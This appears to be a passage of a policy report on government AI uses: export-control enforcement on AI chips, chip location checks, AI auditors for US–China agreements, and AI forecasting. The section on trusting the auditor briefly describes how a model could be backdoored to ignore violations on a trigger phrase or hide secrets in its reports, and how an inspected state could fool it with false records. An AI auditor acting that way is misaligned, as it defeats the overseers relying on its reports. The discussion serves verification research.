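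BIS's enforcement budget rose by $44 million for fiscal year 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier, and Morrison Foerster puts the increase in the agency's total budget at 23%. If both figures describe the same increase, the total budget rose from about $190 million to $235 million. BIS has asked for another $215 million for 2027, which would more than double the enforcement team and add specialist engineers. By the reasoning above, hiring more investigators makes sense even without a screening tool, and it would make such a tool far more valuable.

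Besides its hiring problem, BIS has been losing staff. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) reported in April that these departures, along with licensing delays and a lack of policy direction, threatened the president's own plan to sell more American chips abroad.

### Sorting licence applications

BIS handled about 30,500 licence applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, up from 60 the year before. At that rate, about 5,200 applications are open at any moment (30,500 × 62 ÷ 365). BIS notes that the legal benchmark is 90 days and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed its work. The 62-day average covers all goods, so it does not show how long buyers of AI chips wait. If it counts only finished cases, it also leaves out the applications that have been stuck longest.

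AI could shorten the wait by doing some of the reading. A model could check that an application is complete, suggest how to classify the product, find similar past decisions and summarise what is known about the buyer. A licensing officer would start with a prepared file, much as DOGE wanted lawyers to start with a drafted repeal. But the officer could anchor on the model's suggestion, as reviewers of Consult's themes may have done. Wrongly marking a smuggler's application as routine is also a much worse mistake than wrongly sending an honest one for closer review, because the honest exporter loses some weeks, while smuggled chips may never be recovered.

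A reasonable design would let the model move applications only towards closer review. Officers would then save less time, because they would still have to read the easy cases.

Faster reading would not fix the lack of policy direction. In January 2026 the administration stopped presuming that it would refuse certain chip sales to China and began to consider them case by case. If nobody has decided which cases should succeed, preparing a file will not shorten its wait. BIS also shares the decisions with other agencies, which would need to work faster too.

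### Seeing data centres from above

Large data centres are hard to hide. A big site needs a substation and usually a construction permit. It also needs rows of cooling equipment outside the building, because AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Satellite images show the cooling equipment, and its size gives a rough measure of how much power the chips inside can use.

Epoch AI, a small independent research group, estimates the power capacity of data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. It puts the largest operating site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at roughly a gigawatt, or a million kilowatts. If each chip, with its share of the surrounding equipment, draws about 2 kilowatts, that is enough for about 500,000 chips.

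The same method works for sites that BIS could hardly expect to inspect, such as data centres in China. A government with more money, better images and legal powers to demand records should be able to do at least as well as Epoch. So if a government doesn't know where the biggest data centres are, that is due more to its priorities than to limits in the technology.

AI could extend this work to unknown sites. Image-recognition software could scan new pictures of a whole region every month and flag building sites with the kind of cooling and power equipment that AI data centres use. An analyst would then check each one. False alarms would be a problem here too, because warehouses, factories and ordinary data centres greatly outnumber AI data centres. But an analyst can dismiss a wrongly flagged warehouse in a few minutes, whereas checking a wrongly flagged shipment may require a trip abroad.

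A satellite image shows how much power a site can use, but not which company's chips are inside, whether they arrived legally or who is using them. Diverted chips spread over several small buildings might not show up. The method is better for estimating national totals than for finding a missing shipment.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

BIS could locate a chip without AI by making the chip report its position. One method works because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server in Singapore sends a chip a random number, and the chip replies with a code that only its secret key can produce. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 30 milliseconds. The check is reliable only if the key stays secret, and a slow reply may only be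 due to a bad connection.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require some form of checking for advanced chips sent abroad. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade body, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and the story depends on Foster's account.

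The bill had not become law by 5 December 2026. It has reached the following stage:

- On 26 March the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version. Kozlowskyj describes this as approval by Congress, but the full House had still to vote.
- By July lawmakers were moving to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.
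- On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the plan. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's description of a "significant endorsement". According to Faisal, Scott's was the last approval that the plan needed.

Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, and the president has to sign it. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Even so, in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an AI safety campaign group said there was no more than a 65% chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass.

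The committee's version of the Chip Security Act, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), lets Commerce choose among several kinds of "chip security mechanism", including periodic audits at the buyer's site. Enacting it would therefore not put a tracker on every chip. Rehman objects that a buyer who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them, and the allegations in the Super Micro case support the objection. Surprise visits would be better, but they would count toward the small number of visits BIS can make.

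The committee's text also gives Commerce a year to impose the requirement. If the president signs the bill in December 2026 and the department takes the full year, the first checks will begin 31 months after the bill's introduction. The requirement applies when somebody exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so it might miss many of the chips already abroad.

Nvidia announced on 30 November that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. BIS would then rely on Nvidia for evidence about Nvidia's own customers.

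### The rule on renting chips from abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could often use restricted chips without smuggling them, by renting them from a data centre in a third country that had bought them lawfully. This was possible because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling access to computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. In February, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called this "a path of least resistance" around the controls.

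As a partial remedy, a January rule in the Federal Register requires buyers of certain chips licensed for China to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. The institute considered the new licence requirements difficult to audit and enforce. In the same month, the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would give BIS explicit power over remote access.

A broader rule took effect on 19 November. It requires exporters to get a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in Macau, or in China or another country under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places.

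"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it handles. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. The rule counts data centres that are linked to work as one together, so a provider can't avoid the threshold by dividing the chips among several such sites.

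About 760 H200s need only around a megawatt, a thousandth of the power of Colossus 2. BIS therefore couldn't use satellite images to tell whether a provider had crossed the threshold, and a location check would only confirm that the chips were where they should be. The useful evidence is in the provider's customer records. The rule requires data centres and exporters to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. AI could help them and BIS trace ownership through several countries' company registers. But if the owners have concealed their role, a model that reads only public records may clear the customer with unjustified confidence. BIS could ask for a provider's usage logs, but these contain other customers' secrets. The same problem arises when states want to verify each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

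The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which BIS has to enforce. The rule also gives BIS more applications to process by adding licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Data centres that already provide significant compute to the restricted companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. If BIS takes its usual 62 days, those that apply after mid-December will probably miss the deadline.

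## AI inspectors for international agreements

BIS can refuse a licence to a company that will not open its records, but no government has that power over a rival state. If the United States and China agreed to limit some kind of AI development, each would want to check that the other was complying. The best evidence, such as model files, code and training data, is also what each country most wants to hide.

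Negotiators faced the same difficulty when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so a full ban required inspections. War on the Rocks points out that inspections could be used for spying as well as for checking compliance. The two sides never agreed on how many to allow, and the treaty they signed in 1963 did not ban underground tests.

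Some researchers hope that AI can remove this obstacle through confidential monitoring, in which a trusted AI system examines a state's secret records and reports only agreed conclusions. As of December 2026, no AI agreement is verified this way. Researchers have designed the inspections in some detail and tested a few parts.

### What inspectors would have to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes what verification would involve. This working paper from RAND, an American policy research organisation, draws on 18 expert interviews and covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. One possible rule would require states to test how much each powerful new model would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing the model widely.

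Each state would declare its large projects, and inspectors would have two goals. The first is to verify that the declared projects comply, by confirming that each model came from the process the state described and has the required properties, such as an acceptable test result. The second is to verify that there are no undeclared projects. Inspectors would have to account for all the work done in known data centres and make sure that the state has no hidden data centres or large, scattered collections of chips.

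Nuclear inspectors divide their work in much the same way. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compares the nuclear material in a state's facilities with the state's accounts. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed a secret weapons programme in Iraq, the agency also gained stronger powers to look for undeclared activities.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent sources of evidence, which they call layers:

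- Security features built into AI chips could make the chips log their activity for confidential analysis. This would give the clearest view of what the chips do, but the states would have to trust the chips' suppliers.
- Network taps, which both sides would vet, could intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. Engineers could add some versions to existing chips.
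- Sensors such as power meters could estimate how much computing a data centre does. Secure computers would then re-run parts of the declared work and check whether it adds up to that total.
- Whistleblower programmes would encourage and protect employees who report violations.
- Interviews with employees could expose inconsistencies in a state's account.
- National intelligence agencies could gather evidence by spying. They need nobody's permission, but other countries can't easily check what they find.

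According to Baker and colleagues, a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and several layers would make up for one another's weaknesses. States could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews fairly quickly, though how well these work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The chip features, taps and sensors still need years of engineering, and until then a determined state could probably get around them.

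Simple physical inspections could also start early. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, suggests in its *Summary* (2026) that international inspectors could visit data centres to count chips, look for tampering and install cameras. It compares this to START, the US–Russian treaties on nuclear weapons.

### Which checks need AI

Many checks need no AI. For example, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes limiting the connections between groups of chips so that they can run a finished model but not train a large one. Running a finished model only requires sending questions into a group and answers out, while training one model across many groups requires them to constantly exchange updates to the whole model.

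For a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and groups of 128 chips, Scher and Thiergart estimate that training would move 131 gigabytes a second in each direction, while ordinary use would need at most about 85 kilobytes a second. Better training methods might cut the training traffic 10,000-fold, to about 13 megabytes a second. Even then, a cap of 125 kilobytes a second would make training roughly 100 times slower and still leave room for ordinary use. An inspector could check the cap by examining cables and switches, without seeing any code.

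AI is useful when checking compliance requires someone to read and judge secret material. Scher and Thiergart's main example is an "Evaluations Bot" that two countries would build together to test each other's models. Good tests often require repeated experiments on a model, and even retraining it, which takes direct access to its files. A country is unlikely to give foreign scientists that access, but it might give it to a program that outputs only the result. AI could also sort through surveillance video from data centres, which would take human inspectors too long.

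Another of their proposals is a classifier that reads people's questions to a model and the model's answers, and reports only whether each exchange is permitted. The classifier could miss most forbidden exchanges and still be useful. If it recognises only 1% of them, and a serious violation requires 1,000, its chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%, assuming each detection is independent. Detections would not be independent if the monitored state learned which topics the classifier misses, so Scher and Thiergart would hide the classifier's workings from that state. People would still have to examine the flagged exchanges, perhaps as a multinational committee in a sealed room, and false alarms would add to their work.

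In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that AI able to do secret work and release only a harmless result would arrive in one to four years, or between late 2025 and late 2028.

### An inspection in state A

Forethought's 2026 *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes how an AI auditor could handle an inspection. In a hypothetical agreement, states A and B promise to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and not to release any that exceeds an agreed limit. B wants to check that A is complying.

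1. A and B agree on the questions, such as "Did A test every model it released this year?" and "Did any released model exceed the limit?"
2. They choose an AI auditor that both trust and approve its instructions.
3. A gives the auditor its test results, release records and code. The auditor finds five released models but only four sets of results, and asks A for the fifth.
4. The auditor writes a report that answers the questions. It also describes how satisfied it is with its access to the data, and whether it met any attempts to mislead it.
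5. Both states receive the report, and the auditor's operator deletes A's data.

B's government then decides what to do about the findings. Another inspection, with the roles reversed, would check B.

Forethought considers AI inspectors technically harder to build than most of its other designs, because the most useful versions need to be extremely reliable. It suggests starting with legal and financial audits, where a company could, for example, prove to investors that it was viable without showing them its detailed accounts.

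A longer report can reveal more. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter design for a regulator who wants to know whether a company stores its customers' data safely. The regulator and the company agree on a model and its exact instructions, and the system can output only "YES" or "NO".

Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^20, or about a million, possibilities. A large AI model takes trillions of bits to store, so nobody could smuggle one out through the answers. But even one answer can reveal something sensitive, such as whether A has a model that can design a virus. B also can't learn what went wrong from a bare "NO". The fuller report in Forethought's design is more useful, but it could leak more secrets.

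### Trusting the model and the machine

Both sides need to trust how the auditor was built. If B built it alone, A might fear that B had trained it to hide A's secrets in its reports. If A built it alone, B might fear that A had trained it to ignore violations whenever it saw a certain phrase. Scher and Thiergart propose building it jointly. This would make tampering harder, but each side would need experts who could spot hidden behaviour in a model, which is much harder than spotting it in ordinary software.

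Publishing the auditor's model would let both sides study it. Shumailov and colleagues point out that fully checking the system is impractical unless the model and software are open. But they also warn that anyone with a copy of the model can search offline for inputs that fool it. The inspected country could therefore practice against the model as many times as it liked before the inspection.

The states also need to know that the approved model is the one running. A chip can prove this through remote attestation. The model runs in a sealed part of the chip that other software can't read or change. The chip calculates a hash of the model, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. As in a location check, the inspector sends a new random number each time so that nobody can reuse an old proof. The chip signs the number and the fingerprint with a secret key, and the inspector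 compares the fingerprint with that of the approved model.

In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) describe a working prototype they built on commercial Intel and Nvidia hardware. It produces signed proofs of which model ran, which records it read and which answer it gave. The proofs added less than 0.2% to the running time, so the extra computing time is not an obstacle.

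Attestation works in the laboratory, but that doesn't mean it would work between rival states. The prototype depends on everyone trusting the chips' manufacturers, so China would have to rely on American companies to certify inspections by the United States. It also does not cover attacks that extract secrets from physical signals such as power use. Scher and Thiergart warn that Nvidia did not design its sealed mode to resist advanced physical attacks, and that current AI chips may not be secure against a well-funded government.

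*If you can't trust then verify* explains a proposal by Naci Cankaya in which each state would use its own computers, so the two would not have to trust the same chip. The computers would be connected only by light, and glass splitters would copy everything entering and leaving the data centre. When B wanted to audit an output, A would send the data needed to reproduce it to a sealed room, where each side's computer would repeat the calculation. Only a signed verdict would leave the room, and A could inspect it on the way out. The design is at an early stage. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's site, proposes similar protections, including repeating calculations on several different trusted computers and wiping the chips' memory.

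OpenMined, a privacy nonprofit, has already demonstrated a much simpler kind of confidential inspection outside the laboratory, with the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. Lawfare reports that the organisations inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one of them. People cannot read a large AI model the way they can read code before approving it, so the demonstration supports confidential computing more than it supports AI auditors.

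### How well the prototype kept secrets

Sealed hardware stops outsiders from looking in, but the model's answers can still reveal what it read. Duddu and He tested this with three small open models. In one test, a model answered questions about a private document containing secret names and details. Some questions were attacks designed to extract the secrets, and others asked for them indirectly, such as by requesting a description.

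The defence has two stages. The first retrains the model to resist such questions. In the second, another model checks each answer, and a rewriter removes any secrets found. The table shows how often an answer revealed a secret, including in paraphrase.

| Model | Attack questions, no defence | Attack questions, both defences | Indirect questions, no defence | Indirect questions, both defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
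| Ministral-8B | 100% | 3% | 64% | 2% |
| gemma-2-9b | 100% | 1% | 49% | 5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59% | 2% | 66% | 3% |

The models answered the ordinary questions about as well as before. Leaks in the two other tasks, comparing private lists and searching a private database, also fell to 5% or less.

The improvement is large, but a few per cent is still a high chance of exposing a state secret. If each attack question had an independent 3% chance of exposing one, 100 questions would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one (1 − 0.97^100). Agreeing on a short list of questions in advance, as in Forethought's design, therefore protects secrets as well as limiting the inspection.

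Duddu and He used the same model, Qwen3-8B, to check answers for paraphrased secrets and to grade the final results, so the grader may have missed the same leaks as the checker. The rate of word-for-word leaks, which avoids this problem, was also 5% or less. They also specified in advance which names and details were secret. In a treaty inspection, the secret might be an unusual training method that no list of words would capture.

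The models in the experiment are much weaker than the best available, and a stronger auditor might guard secrets better. But it would also understand more of what it read, so a leak could reveal more.

### Detecting false records

Duddu and He's attack questions came from the side that wanted to learn the secrets. In an inspection of A, B would have that motive, but A would want to make the auditor believe false records. A might omit or invent documents, or write them to manipulate the model. The prototype's proofs show that nobody altered the records after A submitted them, but not that the records were true.

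Forethought suggests building a system that tries to tell a real environment from a counterfeit one, then measuring how often it succeeds. Baker and colleagues list a related task, detecting code and data designed to fool inspectors, among the unsolved research problems. Without good results on both, a clean report from an AI auditor would be weak evidence that a government was not cheating.

The other layers would give the auditor evidence that A does not control. Suppose A's data centre has 100,000 chips, enough for 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and power-meter readings are consistent with that total. A's records list 68 million chip-hours of permitted work, and inspectors re-run a sample of it to confirm. That leaves 4 million unexplained. If a forbidden training run needs at least 10 million, A could not have carried one out there that month. But if three of A's data centres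 each had 4 million unexplained chip-hours, they might have done it together, so inspectors would have to add up the gaps across sites and over time.

Random checks would also make false records harder to maintain. In Cankaya's design, B's computer takes a fingerprint of every output as it leaves the building, so A cannot change its account of them later. B then audits a random sample. If a share *p* of all outputs broke the rules, the chance that *n* random checks would find no violation is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls below 5% once *p* is larger than about 3/*n*. So 300 clean checks suggest that less than 1% of the outputs broke the rules, and 10,000 suggest less than 0.03%.

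The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every violation it examines. If it recognises only half, the limits double. The calculation also applies only to outputs from the monitored building. Reading A's declared records will not reveal a data centre that A never declared, so finding one would still depend on chip tracking, informers and intelligence.

### Is the auditor still a tool?

Forethought's auditor would carry out "agentic investigatory probes into the confidential data", choosing which records to open, following up on what it found and asking for missing documents. This makes it an agent, but its range of actions could be very narrow, like that of Virginia's regulatory search agents, because it needs no internet access and no power to change anything except its own report.

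A more strictly non-agentic auditor would read every record in a fixed order and answer fixed questions. Duddu and He's database search works this way, though they chose the design for secrecy, because someone who can see which records a system opens can guess which ones matter. In their tests, such guesses were right 63% of the time with an ordinary search and 5% of the time when the system scanned every record.

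The models took about 2 to 3 seconds per record, so one chip would need three to five weeks to read a million records. More chips would shorten the wait. But a fixed list of questions would not help an inspector follow an unexpected clue, and inspectors will often need such clues to catch a government that is hiding something.

The inspection's confidentiality creates a more serious problem for the non-agentic approach. A lawyer who doubts a finding from SweetREX can open the statute, and an official who doubts one of Consult's themes can read the original answers. B's officials cannot open A's records, because the arrangement is meant to prevent that, and A's officials have little reason to challenge a mistake in their favour. People would still decide how to respond to the report, but nobody with a motive to find errors in A's favour could check it.

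A and B could reduce this risk before the agreement took effect by testing the auditor on invented records, some containing violations, and measuring how often it missed a violation or reported a false one. They would also need a procedure for disputes. *If you can't trust then verify* suggests having a neutral third party's computer review a suspected violation, or sending a team of people to inspect it. The states would have to agree beforehand on who would be on the team and what they could see. If A refused to cooperate, B might treat the refusal as a violation, as nuclear inspectors can.

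### Inspecting institutions at home

Forethought also proposes using AI to check whether public bodies' statements match their internal records, which it calls structured transparency for democratic oversight. Its example is the British Post Office, which prosecuted hundreds of people over losses that its Horizon computer system had wrongly reported. An AI system with access to the Post Office's records might have detected the conflict between what staff knew about the system's faults and what the organisation told the courts.

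In the simpler version, an oversight body that already has a legal right to the records uses an AI tool to read them all and flag inconsistencies. Investigators then examine the serious ones. This avoids the main weakness of the treaty version, because a person can check each flag against the document. It is also closer to what current models can do reliably.

In the more ambitious version, institutions would continually deposit their data in a secure system that no person could read in full. The AI would publish a summary whenever it found inconsistencies. Legislators would probably have to change the law to allow this, and the institutions might resist. Forethought also worries about false accusations and suggests a right of reply. Catching an institution that manipulated its deposits would be as hard as catching a state that cheated.

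One proposed pilot is well suited to secrecy like that over SweetREX. Inspectors general, who investigate US government departments from within, would use AI to review documents that a department had withheld under the Freedom of Information Act and assess whether the legal exemptions applied. The inspectors already have access to these documents, so the pilot would need no new law. Forethought also suggests testing the software on cases whose internal records later became public, such as the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron. Investigators already know much of what those records contain, so they could count the tool's mistakes.

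### Precedents and promises

The best precedents come from nuclear arms control. The IAEA places cameras and seals in nuclear facilities, and its inspectors have long used software that picks out images where something changes. This saves time because most footage shows nothing happening, and inspectors can still watch the original. An AI system that sorted video from data centres would do a similar job.

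American inspectors spent about two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying any container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. The inspections worked even though neither side trusted the other, partly because a missile is much harder to hide than a copy of an AI model.

The nearest precedent for an inspection that gives an answer and reveals nothing else is equipment that the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on in the late 1990s to check plutonium from weapons programmes. The measurements were secret, so the equipment was designed to show inspectors only a green or red light. The three parties never put it into routine use. It was unclear who could be trusted to build even this simple machine, which measured a physical quantity, and an AI auditor would have to make far more complicated judgments.

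The United States has since proposed using AI to verify a treaty, though not one about AI. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The 1972 convention bans biological weapons but has no formal verification system. Russia called the idea "brilliant", and Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the speech a meaningful change in rhetoric, since the United States had long resisted binding verification.

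Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* explains that AI cannot create inspection rights that the treaty's members have not agreed to, and could only help them collect, compare and interpret the information they already share. *A very thin gruel indeed*, a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, argues that a serious initiative should have come with concept notes, a working paper or an official explanation. Russia blocked the agenda of the members' December 2025 meeting, which lasted only a day. A group set up in 2022 to strengthen the convention was still meeting in Geneva in August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

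Some experts doubt that states will agree even on the limits. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls proposals for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality". Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, sees more reason to prepare, because verification research can lower the cost and security risk of a future agreement, making governments more willing to sign one. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. The channel could help the two governments talk in a crisis, but it does not limit what either builds.

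## AI forecasting for governments

Governments can use chip tracking and treaty inspections to learn what others have already done. To prepare for AI, officials also have to judge what will happen next, such as when models will be able to guide an amateur through making a weapon, or whether a rival will keep to a limit. AI forecasters answer such questions with a probability. In the second half of 2026, the best of them were about as accurate as expert human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. There is much less evidence of their accuracy on distant or unprecedented events. Accuracy has also not been enough to get forecasts used. American intelligence agencies paid for good human forecasts for a decade and hardly used them.

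### From a question to a probability

Suppose an official asks whether the Chip Security Act will become law by the end of January 2027. With invented numbers, a forecasting system might go through these steps:

1. It splits the question. Supporters plan to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, so the parts are whether that bill passes in time and whether the Act is still in it.
2. It writes search queries, retrieves news on each part and discards articles that are out of date or off the point.
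3. It estimates a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so the first part gets 95%. If two-thirds of provisions with similar support stay in, the answer is 0.95 × 0.67, or about 63%.
4. It repeats the exercise with several models and gets 50%, 58%, 63%, 67% and 74%.
5. It combines these, here by taking the median, 63%. Then it calibrates the result. If events to which it gave 63% in the past happened 70% of the time, it raises the answer to 70%.

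Designs differ in the details. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a system from the company Cassi AI in which a further model reads the reasoning behind each forecast and sets the final figure. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, enters much simpler bots in its own tournaments. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, each bot searches the news, runs a single prompt of about 30 lines five times and combines the answers. The prompt has the model write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to yes and one that leads to no, and it includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. Bot makers disagree about whether the final calibration step helps.

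A system that follows fixed steps like these is a tool. Many newer forecasters choose their own searches, so they are agents in how they research, though like Virginia's regulatory agents they change nothing outside their own report. A fixed-step bot won the Metaculus bot tournament in early 2025, but in spring 2026 the best one came 18th out of 173. Some of that drop is due to the underlying model, since the 2026 bot ran on GPT-5.1 while most of the leading bot makers who answered a survey used GPT-5.4. Even so, a ministry that insisted on a strictly non-agentic forecaster would probably lose some accuracy.

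### What the scores measure

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. If an event has an 80% chance, a forecaster who gives 0.8 expects to score 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, while one who exaggerates to 1.0 expects 0.20.

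ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test of AI forecasters, adjusts the Brier score for question difficulty and converts it to an index, 100 × (1 − √Brier). A perfect forecaster gets 100, and one that always answers 50% gets 50.

Metaculus uses a logarithmic score to compare two forecasters directly. When an event happens, the bots' score is 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability). If the professionals gave that event 70% and the bots gave it 69%, the bots score about −1.4.

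### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus selects ten professional forecasters for their track records and compares their combined forecast with that of the ten best bots, which it picks by their performance on a separate set of questions. In the latest results, published on 1 December 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within the range of luck (p = 0.935). The last column of the table converts each average score into the probability that would earn it on an event that happened and that the professionals had put at 70%.

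| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals | Equivalent bot forecast |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

In spring, the bots forecast 297 scored questions, 99 of which the professionals also answered. The professionals did better on 64% of the shared questions, but the bots won by larger margins. In the individual rankings, professionals took nine of the top ten places in spring. In summer they took six, including the first four, so people still had a slight advantage individually.

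*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in late August bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament open to people and machines. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the bots, but had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

### ForecastBench and the market price

ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate in past tournaments. Half of the 500 questions in each round are about figures in public databases, such as share prices, and the other half come from forecasting sites and betting markets. In early 2026 superforecasters still led on the whole test by 0.017 Brier points, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. In July the institute announced that several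 AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. By 11 August Cassi's system scored 76.6 on the market questions, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters.

This comparison rests on little human data. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, notes that 39 superforecasters answered on a single day, 21 July 2024, and that only 57 of their market questions have resolved. The AI systems later answered different questions, so the comparison depends on the adjustment for question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams forecast better. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the institute also accepts that the old baseline is becoming less reliable, and it planned a new round for autumn 2026.

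Dominus raises a different problem, which matters more to governments. Each market question came with the current price on the market it was taken from, and that price is itself a good forecast. Copying it would score about 70.9. Of the 527 sets of forecasts Dominus compared with the prices, 442 did significantly worse, and none did significantly better after a correction for testing so many at once. Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who also saw the prices, came closest.

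The institute's own plain language models scored 68.1 with the market price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always answering 50%. Most questions a ministry would ask about AI have no market price. The plain models also lacked Cassi's search and checking steps, so the 51.5 understates what a complete system can do without one. The Metaculus tournaments are better evidence, because the bots had to find their own information and could not see the professionals' forecasts, though they could still look up a betting market where one existed. In a Financial Times test that Good Judgment describes, an AI system predicted American interest-rate decisions as well as the market did, but according to its explanations it relied heavily on market trackers.

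### Early warning and shared expectations

Forecasts help officials decide whether to prepare for a danger before it is certain. Suppose preparing a rule on DNA screening costs £1 million, and being unprepared when the danger arrives would cost £20 million. Preparing is worthwhile once the probability of the danger exceeds 1/20, or 5%, so a forecast can justify preparing for something that will probably not happen. Such a rule may take a year to write and apply, so the forecast has to look at least a year ahead.

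*AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), from the American policy group SCSP, proposes giving intelligence analysts a range of models trained on different data. Analysts would compare the outputs as "data points" instead of treating them as finished intelligence.

Forecasts might also help parties who distrust one another see where they disagree. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* argues that having several agencies forecast the same questions quickly reveals where they agree and disagree. Rival states could agree on the wording of a question, such as whether any developer will train a model above a certain size next year, and each run its own system on it. To agree on the wording, they would have to settle what counts as a breach. Both sides can also check a forecaster's record, unlike an AI auditor's report, because everyone can eventually see what happened.

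But a forecast based on public news leaves out what each government secretly knows about its own plans, and those secrets often cause the distrust. The closest real example was between allies. In February 2023, INFER (2023), an American public forecasting programme, announced that it and its British counterpart would compare forecasts on identical questions about critical science and technology.

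### Rare, distant and new events

The tournaments favour questions with quick, clear answers. Metaculus's spring questions resolved between January and May 2026, and a typical one asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. About half of ForecastBench's market questions were priced within five points of 0% or 100%, so traders already saw the outcomes as nearly certain.

Good scores on such questions are weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare disasters, because the Brier score penalizes errors in small probabilities only slightly. A forecaster who gives probability *q* to an event whose true probability is *p* adds (*q* − *p*)² to the expected Brier score. Suppose the DNA danger has an 8% chance and the forecaster says 3%. The ministry, with its 5% threshold, wrongly does nothing, but the mistake adds only 0.05² = 0.0025 to the expected score, about a seventh of the gap between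 superforecasters and the best AI in early 2026. The logarithmic score that Metaculus uses gives the same mistake a heavier penalty, about 3 points a question. Under either score, it would take around a hundred comparable cases to notice that eight events had happened instead of three, and AI policy does not offer that many.

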